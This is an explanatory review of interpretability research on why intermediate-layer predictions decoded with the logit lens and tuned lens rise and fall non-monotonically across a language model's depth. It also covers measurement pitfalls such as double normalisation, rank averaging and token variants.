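# Why intermediate-layer predictions in language models change non-monotonically with depth

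## How can a prediction be read from the middle of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text. It computes these probabilities in a fixed sequence of steps called layers, and researchers can decode its internal state after each layer into a provisional guess at the next word. The guesses improve with depth on average, but on a single prompt the improvement is often not steady. The correct word may rise close to the top of the ranking, fall and rise again, or it may rank first halfway through the layers but not at the end. Researchers have used such readings to argue that multilingual models pass through English on the way to an answer in another language, and that models work out the unstated middle step of a two-step question. To support these claims, researchers need to know whether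 a fluctuation in the readings comes from the model's computation or only from the decoding.

### From text to scores

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Less common words take several, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer modifies in turn.

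The vector kept at each token position is the residual stream. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, picture it as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Their test model, Gemma-3-4B-it, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a ten-token prompt produces 340 such vectors on top of the ten it starts from. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the same and earlier positions, never from later ones, and a small network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

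$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual-stream vector on entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer computes. Applying the rule repeatedly makes the final vector a running total: the starting vector plus the output of every attention and MLP block along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this additive form as central to the whole enterprise, because it lets a researcher split a model's computation into separate contributions. It also means that a layer has no eraser. To get rid of something an earlier layer wrote, a later layer has to add a vector that points the opposite way.

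A few recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel residual streams, mixed from layer to layer by learned matrices. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one that uses a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs instead. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with parallel streams.

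After the last layer, two operations turn the vector into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then takes the dot product of each row with the vector to give that token a score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials would be about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. A real model does this for its whole vocabulary at every position of the prompt, but only the prediction at the last position is for text that comes after the prompt.

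### The logit lens

Nothing in the arithmetic requires the unembedding to wait for the last layer. A middle vector has the same length as the final one, so the same matrix will accept it. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens. Its relation to the real output is easy to see once the later layers are written out. From layer $\ell$ onward, the model computes

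$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell) + F_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1}) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})\big),$$

with $W_U$ for the unembedding and $L$ for the number of layers. The logit lens sets every $F$ in that line to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

Softmax then gives probabilities, which are the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. After the last layer, no layers remain to set to zero, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, confirmed this for every prompt in a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some descriptions, including that of Barez and colleagues, leave out the normalisation for simplicity.

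On GPT-2, the lens gave sensible readings surprisingly early. Some early guesses were wrong but were the right kind of word. When the model was given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and reached the fragment "aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" as the top guess at a middle layer, and the final prediction was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" before the model's final prediction of a comma. The actual next word is "billion".

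The unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer, so it need not produce meaningful predictions from earlier layers. As nostalgebraist observed, one can imagine a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. Each later layer would be built to account for the rotation, so no information would be lost and the final output would be the same. But applying the unembedding at a middle layer would return nonsense.

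The post gives two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. The first is the residual connection. Each layer computes $h + F(h)$, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave the vector alone, and information stays in the same coordinates unless there is some reason to move it during training. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights are squared, one large change is penalised more than many small ones. Roughly, a change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1 to the penalty, while ten layers that contribute 0.1 each add 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. Training therefore favours models that turn input into output a little at a time.

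These arguments describe tendencies, and Belrose and colleagues found several models in which the logit lens misreads the middle layers. Small steps should produce early layers that resemble the input, late layers that resemble the output, and a gradual change in between. In GPT-2, however, nostalgebraist saw the resemblance to the input vanish after the first layer. The jump was far smaller when each layer was compared with the input instead of the output, as a commenter had suggested. The apparent shape of a trajectory, including any reversals, can therefore depend on what each layer is compared with.

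### What to measure, and for which token

Four measures recur in this literature. The first is the answer's rank when the whole vocabulary is sorted by score, with rank 1 for the top guess. The second is the answer's probability after softmax. The two usually move together, but not always, and *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives an example of why both can be useful. After a word like "The", which almost anything can follow, the top-ranked token may have a probability of only 0.01. After "Harriet Tub", a token with the same probability would rank much lower.

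Accuracy, the third measure, is the share of questions in a dataset for which the correct answer has rank 1 at a given layer. Studies of multiple-choice questions often rank only the answer letters. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) does this with four options, so ranks run from 1 to 4 and random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. Accuracy reflects only the net change between layers, so it can stay flat while many individual answers switch between right and wrong. For example, if ten questions go from wrong to right between two layers and ten others go from right to wrong, accuracy is the same at both layers.

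The fourth measure compares whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final distribution $p$ and the layer's distribution $q_\ell$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree perfectly and grows as the layer gives little probability to tokens that the final output favours. nostalgebraist preferred it as the most complete of the comparisons, since it does not reduce a distribution over 50,257 tokens to the fate of one.

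For studying reversals, whether a plot tracks the true answer or the token the model finally chooses matters more than which measure it uses. The rank plots in *interpreting GPT* track the model's final top guess, and KL divergence from the final output likewise compares each layer with that output, whether or not it is correct. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counts a layer as accurate if its top three tokens include the one the model finally ranks first. One model's score reaches 40% in the middle layers and later climbs towards 100%, but it has to end at 100% because the last layer is compared with itself. Curves like these show how early a model reaches its final answer, but they cannot show it losing a correct one, because a switch from the correct answer to a wrong final answer appears as an improvement.

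Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tracked both the model's final choice and the correct answer, and in one case the final choice rose in rank while accuracy fell. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the option the model finally picks makes its biggest jump in the ranking at layer 23 of 32, where its average rank improved from 2.11 to 1.58. By definition, it ranks first at the last layer. Accuracy averaged 0.41 from layer 23 on but was 0.32 at the last layer. Since they used 100 questions, the model must have ranked the correct option first at some layer from 23 on, and a wrong one first at the end, for at least nine of them. Some of those nine may have been right by luck, since chance alone would give 25 correct answers, and on the other three question sets the same model's accuracy rose 14 to 17 points over the same stretch. Tracking only the model's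 final choice would not have revealed the drop on SuperGPQA, though it is a single case from a small sample.

### Two shapes of reversal

A reversal is a case in which the answer's rank or probability is worse at a later layer than at an earlier one. "The answer" means the true answer unless a study defines it differently. This definition includes trivial drops, such as from rank 4,000 to rank 4,010, so any count of reversals depends on how large a drop must be to be included.

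Larger reversals come in two shapes, shown here with invented ranks. In a dip that recovers, the correct token's rank might be 4,000, 60, 5, 48, 2 and 1 at successive readings. The model answers correctly, and only the drop to 48 needs explaining. In a peak followed by a loss, the ranks might be 4,000, 60, 3, 1, 2 and 6. The model answers wrongly even though the correct token ranked first at a middle layer.

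The last number in each sequence is reliable because the lens is exact at the last layer, but the earlier numbers depend on the lens. The 48 might be a real setback or a bad reading of a vector in which the answer was intact. The 1 in the losing sequence could also be an accident of decoding that never reflected a lead in the computation. The model still reaches the answer after the dip but not after the loss, and there is no reason to assume that one mechanism produces both.

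A word's probability can also fall from a peak because the model is correctly following an instruction. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. On prompts where the model obeyed, the forbidden word's average probability under the logit lens peaked around layer 25 of 28 and then fell. Among those with the strongest pull towards the word, it finished at 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction. Where the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising. The curve for the obedient prompts has the same shape as the curve for a correct answer that the model loses, so judging whether the fall is a mistake requires knowing the instruction.

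### Testing whether a reading matters

A lens shows what a vector looks like in the output vocabulary. Zahedi and colleagues warn that it can therefore show a word that plays no part in the computation, or miss one that does. It missed such a word in GPT-2. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word poorly until the last few layers. The model must have carried some usable information about the word all along, in a form the lens did not pick up.

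Three other methods can help check a reading. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, can show that information is present at a layer even if no lens displays it, but not that later layers use it. An ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, and can show that the model's answer depended on that output. If the answer doesn't change, another component may have compensated. Activation patching copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and can show that this state is enough to carry a difference between the prompts.

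Zahedi and colleagues demonstrate patching in Gemma-3-4B-it. They gave the model a list of countries and capitals ending with Russia, which it normally completes with "Moscow", and replaced the vector at the Russia position with the one from an otherwise identical prompt about Japan. Doing this at any layer up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow" because later positions had already received the information they use from that token.

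## How common are reversals, and what do they look like?

The first lens results showed little sign of reversals. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's middle-layer predictions approached the final prediction gradually, and often came close to it long before the last layer. But the post's plots would have hidden many reversals. They skipped every other middle layer, so a drop lasting one layer could go unseen. The colours for ranks stopped changing at rank 100, so a fall from rank 200 to rank 2,000 would look like no change.

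The post's clearest exception to gradual convergence is the second "plasma", which ranked poorly until the last few of the model's 48 layers. At the first "plasma", the word itself kept an unusually good rank in the lens through the later layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep a rare word available at its own position so that later positions can copy it, though this didn't explain why other words faded quickly where they first appeared. If the guess is right, the answer appeared late because attention brought it to the last position late. The answer's rank didn't improve steadily, but this isn't a reversal because the rank stayed flat for many layers and then rose, without getting worse.

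### Right at some layer, wrong at the end

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports figures from which we can calculate the losses hidden by average accuracy. Balogh ran GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, on 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia articles. Balogh decoded each layer with the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction to the vector before unembedding it, and checked whether the top guess matched the next token in the text.

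Accuracy rose from 3.5% before the first layer to 39.0% after the last, without dropping at any layer. Yet 47.0% of tokens were the top guess at some layer (the other 53.0% never were), so 8% were the top guess at some layer but not at the end. A token can therefore lose its place as the top guess even after what Balogh calls "lock-in", the layer at which it first becomes the top guess.

This table shows the layer where the gap begins. The second column is Balogh's tuned-lens accuracy, the third is the running total of lock-in shares by layer, and the fourth is the difference between them.

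| After layer | Right now | Right now or earlier | Once right, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 24.6% | 28.3% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 34.9% | 40.2% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 43.9% | 6.6% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 46.9% | 7.9% |

About 16,000 tokens, roughly one in six of those that ranked first at some layer, had lost the lead for good by the final layer. These losses are spread over the whole depth of the model, and the last two layers together add 2.6 points.

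The 8 points undercount reversals because they leave out every word that lost first place and regained it, and every word that slipped from, say, rank 3 to rank 40 without ever leading. They may also overcount the answers that the model worked out and then lost, since some early predictions are right by luck. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens tends to show frequent words in the early layers. A guess like "the" will often be correct by chance. In Balogh's data, 15.0% of tokens had already ranked first by layer 4. The published shares do not show which of those were lost later, so in principle nearly all of the 8 points could be lucky early guesses.

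Balogh also found cases where the correct token ranked first just before the model's final MLP and then lost its lead. Early luck explains these losses less easily, because the token was still leading so late in the model. Balogh compared predictions before and after the final MLP, and grouped tokens by how many of seven particular neurons were active. All seven tend to be active in predictable text. Among the 77,950 tokens where all seven were active, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, or about one case in 22. Accuracy rose by about 5 points, but the correct token's average probability fell by 0.02.

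Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, looked at the shapes of individual trajectories in a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B, using the plain logit lens. The corpus was 2,500 sentences from news, scientific abstracts, children's stories, tweets and code. Rathi sorted the rank trajectory of each true next token into one of three classes:

- "Smooth early" tokens improve steadily and enter the top 100 before the middle of the network. They make up 17% of the total.
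- "Late rise" tokens rank poorly for most of the depth and improve sharply in the last quarter. They make up another 17%.
- "Flat or erratic" tokens either stay at a poor rank or move up and down without settling. They make up the remaining 66%.

The third class is too mixed to show that two thirds of trajectories are erratic. It combines words that never move with words that oscillate. It also seems to include trajectories that fit nowhere else, such as a steady rise that reaches the top 100 a little after the midpoint. Rathi describes tokens in this class as never entering the top 100 cleanly, but 41.5% of them ranked first at some layer.

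Among the late risers, which allow a firmer estimate, 27.8% ranked first at some layer. At the last layer, 86.1% of the model's predictions were wrong, even with synonyms and similar words counted as right, so at most 13.9% of late risers can have ranked first there. If both percentages cover the same tokens, at least half of the late risers that ever ranked first had lost that rank by the last layer. Rathi also notes that many late risers reach rank 1 briefly and then drop back. However, late risers make up only about 2% of the corpus, and Rathi considers the lens unreliable in this model before layer 10.

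A word can lose first place only if it ranked first at some layer, and how often that happens depends heavily on the kind of word. In Rathi's corpus, 81.4% of verbs never ranked first at any layer, compared with 32.6% of determiners such as "the" and "this". Unlike questions with a single right answer, ordinary text often allows many reasonable next words, so a "wrong" final guess in either study may be a good continuation.

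### Multiple-choice questions settle abruptly

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets. They define the "hard decision layer" as the layer where the model's final choice makes its largest average jump in the ranking of options. The order of the four answer letters changes often before this layer, and accuracy is mostly near chance. The top option mostly stays the same afterward.

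The pattern is clearest in Qwen3-4B on QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts. Accuracy was 0.31 before layer 25, 0.70 from that layer on, and 0.72 at the end. The average rank of the finally chosen option went from 2.31 to 1.04 in one step. (The paper describes such middle figures as averages over the later layers in one table and as the accuracy at the decision layer alone in another. The accuracy right after the jump is therefore uncertain.)

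Much of the fluctuation in these plots therefore comes before the letters have any clear relation to the right answer. If the correct letter ranks first at layer 10 and third at layer 11, it has dropped in rank, but with accuracy near 25% there is no reason to think the model had found the answer at layer 10. Counting such changes as reversals would make reversals look very common without showing that the model had lost anything.

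The form of the question also affects how abrupt the change looks. When the options were labelled with Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy on the same questions rose from 0.57 after the decision layer to 0.77 at the end, so a good part of the improvement came late. The final accuracy was slightly higher than with letters. In a brief test on free-form answers to arithmetic word problems, Qwen's top token also stabilised around layer 25, but the other candidates showed no clear pattern.

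Accuracy rarely fell after the decision layer. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was higher at the last layer than for the layers after the jump. The exceptions were Qwen on CommonsenseQA, which lost one point, and Llama-3.1-8B on SuperGPQA, which lost nine.

Sampling error could explain Llama's drop. With 100 questions per dataset, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Both accuracies come from the same questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. Treating the accuracy before the drop, 0.41, as that of a single layer gives a net loss of nine correct answers. If nine answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, only about once in 250 times. If 20 went from right to wrong and 11 went the other way, chance would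 produce a split like that about 15% of the time. The number of switches can't be worked out from the published accuracies, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

Two other facts weaken the case for a real loss. First, this is the largest fall among 16 comparisons, and the largest of many differences will often look notable by chance. Second, after Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Llama on other SuperGPQA questions, accuracy rose instead of falling, from 0.31 after the decision layer to 0.40 at the end.

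### Dips and late losses in longer problems

The top prediction can also switch away from the model's eventual output and then return to it. *LayerSkip* (2024), which proposes a way to end a model's computation early, gives an example in which the lens's top prediction at layer 7 was already the eventual output, "range". Another word replaced it late in the model, between layers 22 and 26, and then "range" returned and stayed. This is a single example, chosen for illustration.

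*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) measures refinement depth, the number of layers between the first correct top guess and the point from which the guess stays correct. This is close to the length of such a dip. For example, if a model's successive guesses were wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and right, the refinement depth would be three, because the guess is first correct at the second layer and stays correct from the fifth. A depth above zero means the model lost the correct answer at least once and recovered it. Questions that the model finally gets wrong have no stable correct guess, so the measure misses permanent losses.

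Kongmanee applied this to questions that come with several documents, only one of which contains the answer. The gap was longest, and accuracy lowest, when that document was in the middle of the input rather than near the beginning or end. The first correct guess came at a similar depth wherever the document was, but the model needed many more layers to settle when the input was long and the document was in the middle. Kongmanee plots these averages over ten runs but gives few exact numbers. The length of a gap also doesn't show whether it contains one long dip or several short ones.

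In models that take images, the path also varies with the quality of the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) applied the tuned lens to three such models answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a blue cylinder. How the probability of "yes" changed across the layers depended systematically on the noise added to the image and on the object asked about. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe estimated the noise level with a squared error of 0.03 when given the top two scores from every layer, and 0.78 when given only the final two scores, against a baseline of 1.00. The path contains information about the image that the final scores have mostly lost, although a smooth path could carry it as well as a jagged one.

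Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, controlled difficulty more directly by using short stories about families. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to complete the statement that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten such relations. They tested 100 stories of each length on models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

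Curth and colleagues used the logit lens to add up the probability of all 14 possible relation words at each layer. In every model, the total became very high about two thirds of the way through the layers. In almost all of them, it then dipped in the final layers as the whole distribution spread out. They suggest that the last layers may make the model's confidence more realistic. This reversal in probability need not change the answer, since "daughter" could fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and still be the top guess.

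The answer did change for one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, whose accuracy on the ten-step stories reached up to 50% at middle layers and ended at 10%. Choosing the best middle layer after the fact slightly inflates the 50% figure, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a 40-point fall over 100 stories. The fall may have little to do with family relations, though, because the top token at the last layer was often a row of underscores, like the blank in a worksheet. Curth and colleagues believe this may be partly because the model was trained to expect a particular chat format, which the experiment left out. A blank as the top token is a wrong answer, but it does not show that the model had switched from "daughter" to "niece".

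Misleading examples in the prompt can also make accuracy peak at middle layers and then decline, according to earlier work that Curth and colleagues cite.

### Following the answer without the vocabulary

All the readings so far pass through the unembedding, so a fault in the decoding could affect any of them. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, avoided this problem by comparing states with each other. Rana asked 2,256 factual questions of four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The same answers recur across questions. For example, "Argentina" is the answer for many different people, towns and films. For each layer, Rana averaged the states of all the training questions to which a model gave the same answer, and called the average that answer's centroid. Readability is the share of new questions whose state is closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

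Readability jumped within a single layer in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. Each model was still within 2 percentage points of its peak 90% of the way through its layers. Like the multiple-choice results, this looks like a sudden rise followed by a plateau, and here the lens cannot have produced that pattern.

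In the layers before the jump, readability ranged from 20% to 55% across the four models, but in the last of those layers it was at most 35%. In at least one model, it must therefore have fallen by about 20 points before it rose. Rana suggests that the early signal may reflect what the model associates with a name before it retrieves the fact. The model also seems to make little use of that signal in answering. Rana took questions that a model answered wrongly and shifted the state from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's. This corrected at most 1% of the answers when done before the jump, and 83% to 97% when done late in the network.

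Readability follows the answer the model gives, so it cannot show a right answer being lost. Rana's analysis of near misses comes closer. These are questions that a model answered wrongly in its own words but got right as multiple choice, in most cases regardless of the order of the options. Rana ranked the candidate answers by how close their centroids were to the state at the jump layer. For near misses, the right answer's median rank was 1 or 2, depending on the model. Where the median was 1, the right answer was the closest candidate for at least half of the near misses, yet the model gave a different answer. Some of these may be misreadings, since the closest centroid at that layer matched the model's eventual answer only 67% to 83% of the time, but they are candidates for a real loss that does not depend on the output vocabulary.

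### Which shapes go with which tasks

For questions with a short, fixed set of answers, predictions typically fluctuate with little relation to the final answer, then jump, then plateau. Reversals before the jump are frequent and probably unimportant, and the few losses after it are mostly small enough to be chance. In ordinary text, there is no common jump, and different words become the top prediction at different depths. In Balogh's examples, "Lincoln" led after "Abraham" from the first layer, while "moon" overtook "planet" only at the second-to-last layer. A noticeable minority of correct words lead for a while and then fall behind. Long inputs and chains of reasoning seem to produce more dips and late declines, but the evidence is limited to Kongmanee's averages and to probabilities from a single kind of story.

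The evidence is weakest on how often a model's prediction gets substantially worse after it has clearly found the correct answer, which is the question that matters most for explaining reversals. None of these studies sets a minimum size for the drop and counts the cases that meet it. The two that track individual words in ordinary text use models with 124 million and 600 million parameters, far smaller than the models in wide use. Most of the other results rely on the plain logit lens, so some of the dips they show may be measurement errors.

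## Can the way ranks and probabilities are computed create a reversal?

A token's rank and probability depend on the logits of all the other tokens, so they can fall even when the model has lost no information about the answer. Suppose that at one layer the answer has a logit of 2.0 and two rivals have 1.5 each. At the next layer, the answer rises to 3.0 and both rivals rise to 3.5. The answer's rank falls from 1 to 3 because the rivals' logits rose more. If these were the only tokens, its probability would fall from 0.45 to 0.23.

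Candidates do rise together in practice. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible falsehoods. Both probabilities were low through the early layers, then jumped at the same layer. During such a jump, two candidates can swap ranks while both become more probable relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

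A higher logit doesn't prove more support for the answer either, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. If the average logit across the vocabulary had also risen by 1.0 in the example, the answer would have gained nothing on a typical token. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of letter counting, avoids this problem by subtracting the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers from the correct count's logit. In the example, that difference falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The fall confirms that the answer lost its lead, but it doesn't show whether the layer lowered the answer's logit or raised those of the wrong answers. Comparing the answer's logit with the average over the whole vocabulary helps to tell these apart.

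The choice of measure also affects how large a reversal looks. With only two tokens, a one-logit gain raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the tokens start tied, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 if it starts five logits behind. Datta and colleagues therefore use logit differences instead of probabilities to trace the effects of individual components. Ranks are most sensitive where many tokens have similar logits. If 10,000 tokens were spread evenly over a range of one logit, a token in the middle of that range would fall 1,000 places if its logit dropped by 0.1.

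### A longer vector gives a flatter distribution

The final normalisation can lower a token's probability without changing the ranking. For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0. A later layer then adds a vector at right angles to the current state and to all three tokens' rows in the unembedding. If the added vector is √3 times as long as the state, the sum is twice as long as the state, by Pythagoras' theorem. The added vector doesn't change the dot products, but the normalisation now divides by twice the length, so the logits become 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67, but it still ranks first.

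In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last layer of trained models that do almost exactly this. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on any logit. A few "entropy neurons" write almost entirely into those directions. To test how these neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, and for some of those it removed most of the effect of replacing the activation. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

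Entropy neurons don't always lower confidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that raising one neuron's activation sharply increased the normalisation scale and left the ranking of tokens largely unchanged, but it also describes cases in which more activation made the distribution sharper. The effect depends on the normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, in which the same neurons remain but can no longer change confidence through the normalisation scale.

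This mechanism might partly explain the slight fall in the correct token's average probability that Balogh found at GPT-2 Small's final MLP. It is unlikely to explain the cases where that MLP moved the correct token out of first place, because dividing every logit by the same number cannot change their order. However, GPT-2's normalisation also adds a fixed learned vector after rescaling, and the vector's contribution to each logit does not shrink, so two nearly tied tokens could still swap places.

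### Normalising the last layer twice

A programming error can make a model appear to have a late reversal when it has none. Researchers often take hidden states from Hugging Face's transformers library, which returns them as a list with one entry per layer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) checked the library's code for Qwen2 and Llama models and found that the middle entries are raw residual-stream vectors, but the last has already passed through the final normalisation. A script that applies the logit lens, including that normalisation, to every entry therefore normalises the last one twice.

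Applying the normalisation twice can change which token ranks first, because the normalisation in these models also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and the second pass applies the weights again. Without the weights, the second pass would change nothing. Suppose a state is (3, 1), the weights are 1 and 2, token A's score is the first coordinate and token B's is the second. Up to a common factor, one pass gives (3, 2), which ranks A first, and a second pass gives (3, 4), which ranks B first.

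Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured the effect of this mistake after making it in an earlier version of their paper. They used 50 questions per model to check how often the top token computed with one or two normalisations matched the model's real top token. Across eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, agreement was 96% to 100% with one normalisation and 16% to 88% with two. In five newer Qwen3 models, agreement with two normalisations was at most 34%, and the 8-billion-parameter model never matched its real output. On a layer-by-layer plot, this mistake would make the answer appear to rise normally through the middle layers and drop sharply at the last one.

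Checking only the correlation between the doubly normalised logits and the real ones would miss the error. In Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.956, even though only 16% of the top tokens matched. The earlier paper had concluded that raising the right answer's score to a normal level almost never made that model choose it. In the corrected version, the same kind of edit fixed 90.7% of the model's errors. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew the conclusion, but they had also changed their prompts and questions, so the double normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

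To avoid normalising a state twice, Datta and colleagues normalise it only if it has not already gone through a normalisation layer. Comparing the last reading with the model's actual output also catches this mistake, since the two should match. Small discrepancies can remain when a model stores numbers in a 16-bit format, because rounding can give two tokens identical logits. In the Qwen3 models, every disagreement that remained after correct normalisation was a tie of this kind. When two tokens tie, a drop from rank 1 to rank 2 may reflect only the rule for breaking ties.

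### Averages over very large ranks

Averaging ranks over many prompts can create a reversal that almost none of the prompts show. Suppose the answers to 100 prompts all have rank 10 at one layer. At the next layer, 99 of them improve to rank 2 and one falls to rank 40,000. The mean rank worsens from 10 to about 402.

| Summary | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 10 | 402 |
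| Median rank | 10 | 2 |
| Geometric mean (average of log ranks) | 10 | 2.2 |
| Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share in the top 100 | 100% | 99% |

The mean rank makes the predictions look much worse, while the median and geometric mean reflect the improvement in nearly every answer. The problem mostly disappears when a study ranks only a few options, such as four answer letters.

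The other summaries can also hide changes in rank. Researchers who test systems for filling in missing facts in databases have long faced the same choice of summary. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) notes that the mean treats a change of one place the same anywhere in the ranking, whereas the reciprocal rank responds mostly to changes near the top. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from 100 to 200 lowers it by 0.005. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) points out that a top-100 share treats near and distant misses alike. It would register a slip from rank 100 to 101 but not a fall from 101 to 40,000. The median can hide a real reversal that affects a minority of prompts, so it needs to appear beside the individual trajectories.

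Ranking only the permitted answers can hide the fact that another token ranks above all of them. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) compares this approach with ranking the full vocabulary, using models that label news as real or fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token in the full vocabulary was often an ordinary word instead of either letter. A switch from A to B at such a layer may only mean that two unlikely tokens changed places. The study's main results, which concern the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy, differed by at most about 0.05 between the two approaches, but the direction of the smallest effect depended on which approach was used.

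### Which token counts as the answer?

A plot that tracks a single token can show a correct answer peaking and then disappearing when only its spelling has changed. Many vocabularies contain separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which "Paris" without the space ranks first around layers 20 to 25. It then drops sharply as "Paris" with the space, the correct form at that point in the text, replaces it. The pattern appeared with the study's own decoding method but not with the logit lens, so it may depend on the method used.

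One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all acceptable forms of an answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) does this for "yes" and "no", with and without a space, in upper and lower case, and in Chinese for Qwen models. Adding them up can change which answer ranks first. If two forms of "Paris" had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 and "Lyon" had 0.35, "Lyon" would be the top token, but "Paris" would be the more probable answer, with a total of 0.55.

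Many answers also have several acceptable names that begin with different tokens. Ruscio and Thompson use the first token of one standard name as the target. They tokenise the prompt and answer together to find the form that the tokeniser produces in context. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the target first on 28.4% of 500 questions, but it began its answer with the first token of some accepted name on 33.2%. Plotting only the standard target would therefore count about one in seven of those acceptable beginnings as failures.

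The opposite error occurs when a first token fits several answers, as "New" fits both "New York" and "New Delhi". Llama-3.2-1B began its answer with the target token on 77 questions, but 15 of those full answers were wrong. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reduces this confusion by removing any token that two competing answers share. It also scores a name by the best rank among the first tokens of its main words. Taking the best of several ranks makes a good score more likely by chance, so the study subtracts the result for an unrelated control answer.

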